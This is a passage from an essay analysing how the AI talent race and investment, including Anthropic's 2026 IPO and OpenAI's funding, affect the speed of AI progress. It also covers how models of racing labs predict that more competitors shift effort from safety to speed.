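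With raw compute as the second input, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, so researchers can replace compute quite easily. But frontier models have become much larger, and experiments may have to grow too if they are to be informative about them. So Whitfill and Wu also tried using the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the lab's main training runs, as the second input. Each of these became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero because σ can't be negative in the model.

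The consequences for hiring are very different. Suppose that a lab starts with its researchers and compute in balance, so that 1% more of either raises research output by 0.5%. If compute then stays fixed, the formula gives these increases in research output, before any allowance for duplicated effort:

| Increase in researchers | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0.89 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
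| Double | 47% | 40% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 361% | 192% | 8% |

Doubling the number of researchers raises research output by about 47% when σ is 2.58 and by about 8% when it is 0.1. At 0.1, the lab gains almost nothing from going beyond a doubling, because the extra people have nothing to run their experiments on. But a 10% increase in staff has nearly the same effect in every column. The disagreement over σ therefore matters a great deal for a lab that wants ten times as many researchers, or ten times as many AI copies of them, but much less for a race that adds a modest number of people. The exception is if σ is almost exactly zero, in which case the added people would contribute nothing.

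The data behind both estimates are thin. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Their staff numbers do not separate researchers from salespeople, and they inferred some wages from job advertisements and pay websites. The weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for most labs and years, so they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, so the version that gives zero has no data on how labs behave when that number changes. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would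 not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the years.

The 2.58 estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. The table shows that most of the gain from a doubling remains even at 0.89. A more serious problem is that the estimate collapses once the calculation includes the size of training runs, which should not happen if raw compute were the right input. Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and measure the effect. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

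One episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarcer there than ideas. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the compute used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, and other work took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. However, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the labs are adding compute as well as people. If they add both at similar rates, new researchers help under either estimate.

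The effect of a small change in staff can be estimated without settling the dispute over σ. A lab that spends its money well hires until a dollar spent on researchers adds as much to research output as a dollar spent on chips. The share of its research budget that goes to researchers then roughly equals the percentage rise in output from having 1% more of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the race has given the labs 10% more researchers than they would otherwise have, a figure chosen purely for illustration, research output would be about 3% higher and three years of algorithmic progress would arrive about five weeks sooner. The gain would be smaller if some of the effort is duplication.

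Five weeks would be an underestimate if the race attracts exceptional people. The formula treats all researchers as interchangeable, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. The labs seem to agree with Tadepalli, since Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Sanders and Schneier think such pay rests on a myth of the lone genius, and note that papers by larger teams tend to have more impact. Both views could be partly right, because a star can redirect a team of 50 people without being able to do the work of 50 people alone. But most of these stars were already in the field, so bidding for them mainly moves them between employers.

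### What a hire adds when AI does much of the work

Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI did none of the research in the years they studied, but it now does some. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff ran AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000 worth.

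The 3.1 figure adds up the running time of all agents, and one researcher may run several at once, so it does not mean that research goes 3.1 times as fast, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday. OpenAI warns that its overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these numbers. Agents also still need a lot of help. Among the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required a human to step in at least once.

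Estimates of the speed-up vary. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in April, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Yet in August, Anthropic did not believe AI had even doubled the speed of its research as a whole, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). These estimates can all be roughly right. If half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for experiments, coding four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast.

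AI might make each human researcher more or less valuable, depending on how much of the work it can do. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and assumes that neither kind can easily make up for a shortage of the other. A lab's AI systems might supply ten times as much labour as its human researchers but be able to do only half the tasks. With Tadepalli's value of σ for trade-offs between tasks (0.61), 10% more human researchers would then raise research output by about 8%. The humans are the bottleneck in this case, and each one gets more done than in a lab without AI. If AI could do every task, the same hiring would raise output by less than 1%, because the new people would add little to a large pool of AI labour. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so both percentages are probably too high.

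The labs currently look closer to the first case. OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a tiny part of what its agents write. But people may not keep their advantage in judgement for long. In an Anthropic experiment on difficult moments in real research projects, Claude picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

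How long hiring will matter also depends on whether AI can keep speeding up its own development without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They took the fourfold gain at face value and spread it over the 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, which gives about 9% a point. So progress still needs growing numbers of researchers or chips, although the effect of each point seems to be rising. Tadepalli is less sure that the threshold is out of reach, and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations based on recent trends.

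People who join a lab now arrive while human judgement is still scarce, and some of them work on automating it. Weng reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. If she and her colleagues bring full automation forward by a few months, they will have hastened AGI by more than their share of the headcount suggests. Once research is fully automated, further hiring would barely speed up progress.

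### Who is left to check the labs

When a researcher joins a lab, the public loses an independent expert, even if the lab's research goes no faster. Universities test whether published results hold up, design benchmarks and evaluate AI systems without a commercial stake. Akcigit and colleagues add that universities are well placed to do long-term safety research, which companies may neglect. A government that wants to slow a lab down needs people who understand what the lab is doing and do not work for it.

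In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, published in September 2026, the academics Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier write that expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower", where people use models months ahead of anything the public can try. Friends and colleagues at their universities, Stanford and the University of Texas, have left to join it. Chandar and Frazier fear that society will lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build.

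Chandar and Frazier's essay also shows how much outsiders depend on the labs for information. They take OpenAI's 3.1 figure to mean that agents do 3.1 days' worth of work for each human day, but it measures only how long the agents ran. OpenAI chose which numbers to release, and nobody outside the company can check how much useful research the agents produced in that time.

The losses now extend beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who study how AI affects jobs. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that works on AI and employment, told Tiku that lawmakers are reluctant to act without better data and that there isn't "an endless bench of experts" whom the public trusts. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund backed by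 Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies.

Even academics who never join a lab may avoid research that would embarrass a possible future employer. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, said most people on the floor of his former office at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day. Casper made the vow after a friend who works in Congress told him that lawmakers prefer experts with some connection to industry. If that preference is common, joining a lab may increase a researcher's influence on policy while limiting what they can say.

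There is a case for joining the labs. The three economists get data that no university has, and Kinder expects them to press for more of it to become public. They are all on leave and could return with a better understanding of the companies, although Gonzalez's prediction about his own colleagues suggests that many researchers won't return. Some people join to make the labs safer. Minutes after winning his field's most prestigious award, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. If OpenAI listens to him, he may do more good there than he could from Toronto.

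Outsiders also have access to some things that the labs don't. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, says that nobody can tell from the labs' records of how people use chatbots whether an outsourced worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Finding out requires watching a company redesign its entire workflow, which a university economist can do as well as anyone at a lab.

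## How private investment becomes computing power

Someone who can't get a job at a frontier lab can still buy shares in one. The purchase speeds up AI only if the lab ends up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. But the money may go to another shareholder instead of the lab. Even if the lab gets the money, it may keep it in the bank or bid up the price of scarce chips.

### New shares and existing shares

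In a primary purchase, the buyer pays the company for new shares. In a secondary purchase, the buyer pays another holder for existing shares, so the company gets none of the money. Almost all trading on a stock exchange is secondary, and so are the labs' tender offers.

Almost all the shares sold in Anthropic's November 2026 IPO were new, so almost all the money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders. At $83 a share, Anthropic offered 956.4 million new shares, and existing shareholders offered another 23.6 million (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more new shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies also paid $26 billion for new shares at the same price in a private sale, so Anthropic raised almost $118 billion in all.

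The offering also grew to meet demand. Eight days before setting the price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most $64.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026). It ended up selling more shares at a higher price, so strong demand raised more money for the company. If the number of shares had been fixed, an extra buyer would mostly have taken shares that someone else wanted.

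### What the labs do with the money

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that involved no cash, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Investors held notes whose value was tied to Anthropic's shares, and when the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

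Anthropic has $131 billion in the bank, but even another $118 billion would leave it with far less than it has promised to spend. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure over roughly two decades, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud service. Companies that build data centres must commit money years ahead, and they would hesitate to do so for a customer without reserves. Investors' money can therefore help a lab get more compute even before the lab spends it.

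Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*). Mowshowitz reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. People who buy new Anthropic shares are therefore helping to fund an attempt to automate AI research.

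Anthropic's customers now cover most of its running costs. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, which covered about 97% of its costs. It would have made an operating profit without a $2.0 billion charge, also non-cash, for matching employees' donations.

OpenAI depends much more on investors. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter. Revenue therefore covered a little less than half of its spending. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that cites the Wall Street Journal. With that pay included, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

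An operating loss gives a rough idea of how long outside money lasts, though it differs from the cash a company uses up because companies pay some bills earlier or later than they record them. In November, OpenAI was raising $30 billion at a valuation that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts at $1.25 trillion. If it lost $10.9 billion in cash every quarter, $30 billion would last about eight months. Without investors or lenders, it would have to cut its spending by about half.

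### What a purchase of existing shares does

A secondary purchase can help a lab only by raising its share price. A higher price makes new capital cheaper. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI can raise $30 billion by selling about 2.4% of the company, but at half that valuation, it would have to sell 4.8%. A higher price also lets a lab offer recruits the same value with fewer shares. Venture investors are more willing to fund a young lab if they expect to find buyers for their shares later.

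Economists disagree about how much share purchases move prices. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), studies the opposite behaviour, in which investors refuse to hold shares in companies they disapprove of. Other investors must then hold those shares, but they need only a slightly higher expected return to do so, because most shares are fairly good substitutes for one another. That expected return is the company's cost of capital, which is what it must offer investors for their money.

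In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, investors who avoid a group of companies raise those companies' cost of capital more when the investors hold more of the world's wealth and the companies make up more of the market, and less when the companies' returns closely follow those of other companies. For American investors who avoid companies on social or environmental grounds, the estimated increase was less than 0.005 percentage points. If the model also works in reverse, people who rush to buy AI shares barely lower the labs' cost of capital, because less eager holders sell to them at almost the same price.

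Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen (2021) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, estimating that moving one dollar from bonds into stocks raises the total value of the stock market by about five dollars. Many funds have to keep a fixed proportion of their money in stocks, say 80%, and can't sell much just because prices have gone up. With few willing sellers, a small inflow can raise prices a lot. Investors switch more readily between companies than between stocks and bonds, so buying a dollar of a single company's stock raises that company's market value by less, around one dollar.

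We can test these views by looking at what happens when a share joins an index, because index funds then have to buy it even though joining tells investors little about the company's prospects. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon, 2022) found that joining the S&P 500 raised a company's share price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s. Forced buying clearly moved prices in the 1990s, and other investors seem to have since learned to anticipate it. Share prices of AI labs may respond to buying more as they did in the 1990s, because an investor who wants to bet on AGI has few close substitutes for a share in Anthropic.

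A lab may keep its plans even if its cost of capital changes. A warehouse builder may drop a project if that cost rises from 8% to 9%, but lab executives who expect AI to do most of the world's work would probably build the same data centre at either rate. They would care more if investors stopped offering money altogether.

### A $10,000 example

An investor who spent $10,000 at the IPO price got about 120 Anthropic shares. If all of them were newly issued, Anthropic received the $10,000, less the banks' fees. Without this investor, Anthropic might have sold the same shares to someone else at almost the same price, so the purchase may have added much less than $10,000 to the amount it raised.

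If the buyer waits and pays $10,000 for existing shares on the stock exchange, the seller gets all the money. Suppose that Gabaix and Koijen are right and the purchase raises Anthropic's total market value by $10,000. If Anthropic later sells new shares equal to 8% of the company, about the proportion it sold in November, it will get $800 more for them, as long as the price effect lasts. If the purchase instead adds only one cent of market value per dollar spent, a figure chosen here to represent Berk and van Binsbergen's view, Anthropic's market value rises by $100 and it gets $8 more for the new shares.

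| What the $10,000 buys | Paid to Anthropic | Extra money for Anthropic because of this buyer |
|---|---|---|
| New shares, and Anthropic sells more to meet demand | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |
| New shares that someone else would have bought | $10,000 | $8 to $800 |
| Existing shares, if purchases move prices a lot | $0 | $800, at the next share sale |
| Existing shares, if purchases barely move prices | $0 | $8, at the next share sale |

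A primary purchase thus does at least 12 times as much for the lab as a secondary one, but only if the lab issues extra shares in response. Anthropic did so in November, when it raised the size of its offering. A lab is less likely to do this in a private funding round where investors want more shares than it is willing to sell.

In either case, one person's contribution is tiny. If renting an AI chip costs $3 an hour, $10,000 pays for about 3,300 hours. A lab with a million such chips would use that many hours in 12 seconds. Individual investors affect the speed of AI development only if there are a great many of them or a few are very rich.

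### Who supplies the money

Large technology companies supply much of the money, and they get much of it back as revenue. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's private sale, which made up 22% of the new money. All seven make chips or rent out computing power. When Google buys Anthropic shares and Anthropic rents Google's chips, part of Google's revenue comes from its own investment.

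Some suppliers provide compute first and take payment later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years. These chips can start running without savers buying shares, though Broadcom might be less generous if investors had lost faith in Anthropic.

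State funds also invest in AI companies. Anthropic named GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, as one of two lead investors in its $30 billion funding round in February 2026. A government may fear that its country will be left behind, but that fear is part of the race between states.

The public bought most of the shares in the IPO, largely through funds. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutional investors would "effectively index" the big AI companies, which means buying some of each instead of picking a winner. A teacher whose pension fund does this owns a little of Anthropic without having thought about AGI. The fund's manager may worry about missing out, but mostly about earning less than rival funds this year.

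Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion, and that growth is enough to explain why people want its shares, even if none of them fear a permanent underclass. Supplying just 1% of Anthropic's new money would have taken almost 118,000 frightened small investors putting in $10,000 each. The 10,000 people whom Das described as having passed $20 million could have supplied about 8.5% if each had bought $1 million of new shares, but many of them made their fortunes from AI shares and have more reason to sell some than to buy more.

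People racing for AI wealth may finance the labs more through their pay than through the stock market. An engineer who accepts shares in place of a higher salary leaves the company more cash to spend on chips. OpenAI's share-based pay was $2.6 billion in one quarter. At that rate, it would exceed $10 billion a year, about a third of the $30 billion OpenAI was raising from investors. The saving is smaller than that, since OpenAI would not have paid the full amount in cash. Engineers who want a stake before AGI arrives have a clear reason to accept shares, whereas pension savers usually have no say in which shares they own.

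Fear could also affect investment through a few influential people. A venture capitalist who expects the distribution of wealth to freeze may persuade a fund to invest billions, mostly from people who don't share that belief. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the venture capitalist would also have the usual motive of making money.

### How much capability the compute buys

A lab splits its compute between serving customers and developing new models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The share used to serve customers has probably grown since then, because revenue has grown. Investors' money may still go largely to research, since revenue from customers can cover the cost of serving them.

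More compute improves models mainly by allowing longer training runs with larger models and more data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better algorithms, using more than 200 measurements of how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text. Better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But labs increased their compute even faster, and the paper attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in recent years to this increase.

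That range may understate how much depends on compute, because some algorithms help only those who have a lot of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) repeated training runs with old and new methods. Many celebrated improvements made little difference at small scale. The largest gain came from the switch to the transformer, and its advantage over the older design grew as the training runs got bigger, so a lab with the same ideas but much less money would have gained far less.

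These studies end in 2023, before labs began to train models extensively to reason through problems and act as agents. Nobody has yet measured as carefully how much of the progress since then came from compute and how much from algorithms. The newer methods also use a lot of compute, both in training and when the model works on a problem, so compute has probably remained at least as important as before.

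By a rough calculation, a modest amount of extra money would bring growth in computing power forward by about a week or less. The world's stock of AI chips is growing 3.3-fold a year, so it grows 1% in about three days. Anthropic's total operating costs ran at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter. Suppose that $50 billion of this is for compute, and that frightened investors supply 1% of the new money from the IPO, or $1.2 billion. If Anthropic spent that $1.2 billion on compute within a year, it would have 2.4% more. If its compute grew as fast as the world's chip stock, it would reach the same level about a week later without the extra money.

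The effect could be larger now that labs also use chips to run AI agents that do some of the research. Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If that is right, spending on chips now also pays for some of the work that labs used to have to hire people to do.

Governments could stop additional compute from making AI more capable without intervening in the stock market. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, discuss a limit on the percentage of compute that labs may use for research and development. They think it is very possible that California will pass this or a similar law early in 2027. A lab could still sell shares and buy chips, but it would have to use most of the chips to serve customers.

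### When extra money raises prices instead

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so for a while, labs with more money mostly bid against one another for a limited supply of computing power. If buyers spend 10% more on compute in a year when suppliers can provide only 3% more, the price rises by almost 7%, and about two-thirds of the extra spending goes to higher prices.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that part of investors' money already ends up as profit for the owners of spare chips. In the third quarter, the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It paid the higher price because customers wanted more compute than its existing contracts could supply.

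A lab that pays more for chips can still speed up its own work. If Anthropic outbids a university or an animation studio, frontier labs get a larger share of the world's chips, though the total stays the same. If it outbids OpenAI, the net effect on frontier AI could be close to zero. The same chips might also advance AI more in one lab than split between two, since a single large training run can produce a better model than two runs half its size.

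High prices lead to more supply over several years. Chipmakers use their profits to build factories, and power companies build plants for customers who have signed long contracts. Anthropic has agreements with Amazon, Google, Broadcom and SpaceX for more than ten gigawatts of new capacity, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Google planned to raise $80 billion in 2026 for its own expansion. Money invested now may therefore have little effect on AI in 2027 but a much larger effect around 2030, if AGI has not arrived by then.

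### What a crash would do

A crash in AI shares would first make it harder for AI companies to raise money. If OpenAI's valuation fell from $1.25 trillion to $250 billion, raising $30 billion would mean giving up about 12% of the company instead of 2.4%. Employees would also find its shares less attractive as pay, so it would have to offer more of them or find more cash just when cash was harder to raise. Because investors cover about half of OpenAI's costs, it would probably have to cut research or sell itself to a richer company.

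Anthropic could hold out longer. It has around $250 billion in reserves, including the IPO money, and revenue from customers covers nearly all of its running costs. But its backers' contracts could make a downturn worse. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic might lose money from Google just as its revenue fell. Broadcom notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. And Anthropic would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

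Investors have already shown they can change their minds quickly. The valuation that Anthropic and its banks suggested to investors fell from nearly $2 trillion to about $1.4 trillion in the six weeks before the IPO. OpenAI lowered its reported annualised revenue from $70 billion to $50 billion in October, which Landymore says added to talk of a bubble. Hashim and colleagues thought even Anthropic's record IPO had "failed to calm AI-market jitters".

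A crash would slow AI development less than it would slow the building of data centres. When telecommunications shares collapsed in the early 2000s, the cables stayed in the ground, and the surviving companies could use them cheaply. AI chips would also keep running after their first owners went bankrupt, and a lab with cash could buy them at a discount. But chips become outdated within a few years, so buying them second-hand would limit the slowdown only for a while.

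The same long contracts that would strain a lab in a crash also make voluntary restraint expensive. A lab that stops training new models still has to pay for the chips it has ordered. It could use them to serve customers, but customers may leave if rivals release better models. Shareholders who would accept lower profits for the sake of caution can't easily insist on it. Berk and van Binsbergen advise investors who want to change a company to buy its shares and vote. But at Anthropic, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders and the trust could slow down against investors' wishes, but public shareholders don't have the votes to make them do so.

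## How new labs and rivalry shift effort from safety to speed

Investment in AI pays for new labs as well as more chips for existing ones. A researcher who wants to be rich before AGI arrives can sometimes gain more by founding a company than by staying in a job, and each new company may become another competitor. Economists who model the race mostly find that extra competitors lead every lab to put more effort into speed and less into safety. But more money for existing labs can have the opposite effect.

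### How a departure becomes a competitor

A senior researcher who leaves a frontier lab knows which methods worked there and which failed. Investors who missed the lab's early funding rounds will pay heavily to back that researcher's new company, often before it has a product. A founder who keeps 10% of a start-up worth $12 billion owns $1.2 billion on paper, compared with about $44 million for the average Anthropic employee at the IPO. The start-up may fail, but someone who is already rich from lab shares can afford that risk.

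Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By July it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, and many of its first staff came from OpenAI. A year later, people were moving back to OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, only two of the six co-founders remained and 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, according to 虎嗅网's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026) reports that Barret Zoph, the company's former technology chief, went to OpenAI and then in August to Google DeepMind. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way*, which software compiled from news reports, lists six researchers leaving Thinking Machines, four of them for OpenAI. It covers only 14 moves across the whole industry, so it can't show how common such returns are.

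Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that Thinking Machines was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion even though a third of its team had left. Investors remained interested, so researchers can return to the big labs while the number of labs stays the same.

Not everyone involved fits the picture of a race for wealth. Lilian Weng left OpenAI in 2024 to explore something new, not over any disagreement, according to 虎嗅网. She went back after the strain of being a co-founder had affected her health. Dina (2026) reports in *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* that Murati argues AI has too few structural checks. None of this rules out money as a motive, but founding a company is not enough to show it.

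Other founders had their own ideas about how to build AI. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until it had. In April 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta tried to buy it, failed, and hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 because he thinks language models are a dead end, and his new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. A lab with a different method may not be in the same race, at least until the method works.

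Most new labs are also tiny compared with the leaders. Thinking Machines first raised $2 billion, less than 2% of what Anthropic raised from its IPO and private share sale. But people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and investors now value it more highly than OpenAI. If one breakaway in twenty does as well, these departures matter a great deal.

### Why more competitors mean less safety

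*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) develops an early version of the argument that extra competitors make an AI race more dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

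The model also includes "enmity", $e$, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI works. The team doesn't care who wins if $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1.

Suppose that none of the $n$ teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth $s \times e$ more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in $n$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

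$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

When μ and $e$ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team with four equal rivals rarely wins, so it rarely suffers the consequences of its own reduced safety.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. When capability matters much more than skimping on safety (μ = 6, $e$ = 0.5), the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

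Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replaced the teams with firms that have limited resources. Each firm divides its researchers and chips between speed and safety. Devoting more of them to speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while devoting more to safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely when it arrives. The winner gets a very large reward, but a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

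Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and risk. A single firm that owned the whole pool could move a thousand researchers from speed to safety without fear of being overtaken. If six firms each own a sixth, a firm that does the same gives its rivals a better chance at the reward, and a rival may still cause the catastrophe. So each firm devotes less to safety and more to speed.

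### What more money for each firm does

As firms join, each one's chance of the reward shrinks, but its exposure to a catastrophe does not. If $p$ is the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, the arrival of AGI is worth this much to an average firm:

$$\frac{1-p}{n} \times \text{reward} \; - \; p \times \text{loss from a catastrophe}$$

The total is positive when there are few firms but turns negative above a certain number, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. Every firm would then be better off if AGI never came, but they all race anyway. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm that leaves the market still suffers any catastrophe, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

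More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the number is above it. UChicago Harris describes the safer case, in which a few well-funded firms can work on both speed and safety.

The reason is what each firm gains from delay. In a small market, firms want AGI to arrive. When they are poor, it is decades away, so they spend heavily on speed, partly to get the reward while it is still worth something to them. When they are rich, AGI will come soon anyway, so they can spend more on safety. In a crowded market, firms don't want AGI to arrive, so each has some reason to postpone it by holding back. But when a firm's rivals are rich, holding back postpones AGI only slightly, so the firm might as well try to win.

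A simpler version of the published model, with invented numbers, produces the same pattern. Suppose that a catastrophe would harm a firm as much as winning would benefit it, and that the chance of a catastrophe equals the share of resources that firms spend on speed. Suppose also that a firm with one unit of resources would have about a 10% chance of reaching AGI each year if it spent everything on speed, and that firms discount the future at 5% a year. The critical size is then three firms.

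| Firms | Units per firm | Chance of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 22% | 7.6 years |
| 6 | 1 | 28% | 5.9 years |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 22 years |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 2.4 years |
| 6 | 10 | 29% | 7 months |

The first two rows compare two firms sharing six units with six firms sharing the same total. Having six firms instead of two raises the risk from 22% to 28% and brings AGI forward by almost two years. Giving each firm ten units instead of one lowers the risk from 23% to 21% when there are two firms, but raises it from 28% to 29% when there are six. With three firms, the risk is 25% regardless of how many units each has.

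This complicates the case against the individual race. Buying new Anthropic shares gives an existing lab more resources, while funding a start-up can add a firm. Both kinds of investment hasten AGI, but in a small market, funding an existing lab might make AGI less dangerous. People who worry more about how AGI goes than when it comes could therefore prefer that savers fund a few big labs.

Nobody has estimated how many real firms it would take to cross the critical size. In the simplified example, the critical size depends on how a firm's leaders compare the catastrophe with the reward. If they think a catastrophe would hurt them only a tenth as much as winning would benefit them, the critical size is 12 firms. If they think it would hurt them ten times as much, the critical size is just over two, so any race among three or more labs exceeds it. The leaders' own estimates determine the critical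 size because firms in the model ignore harm to everyone else.

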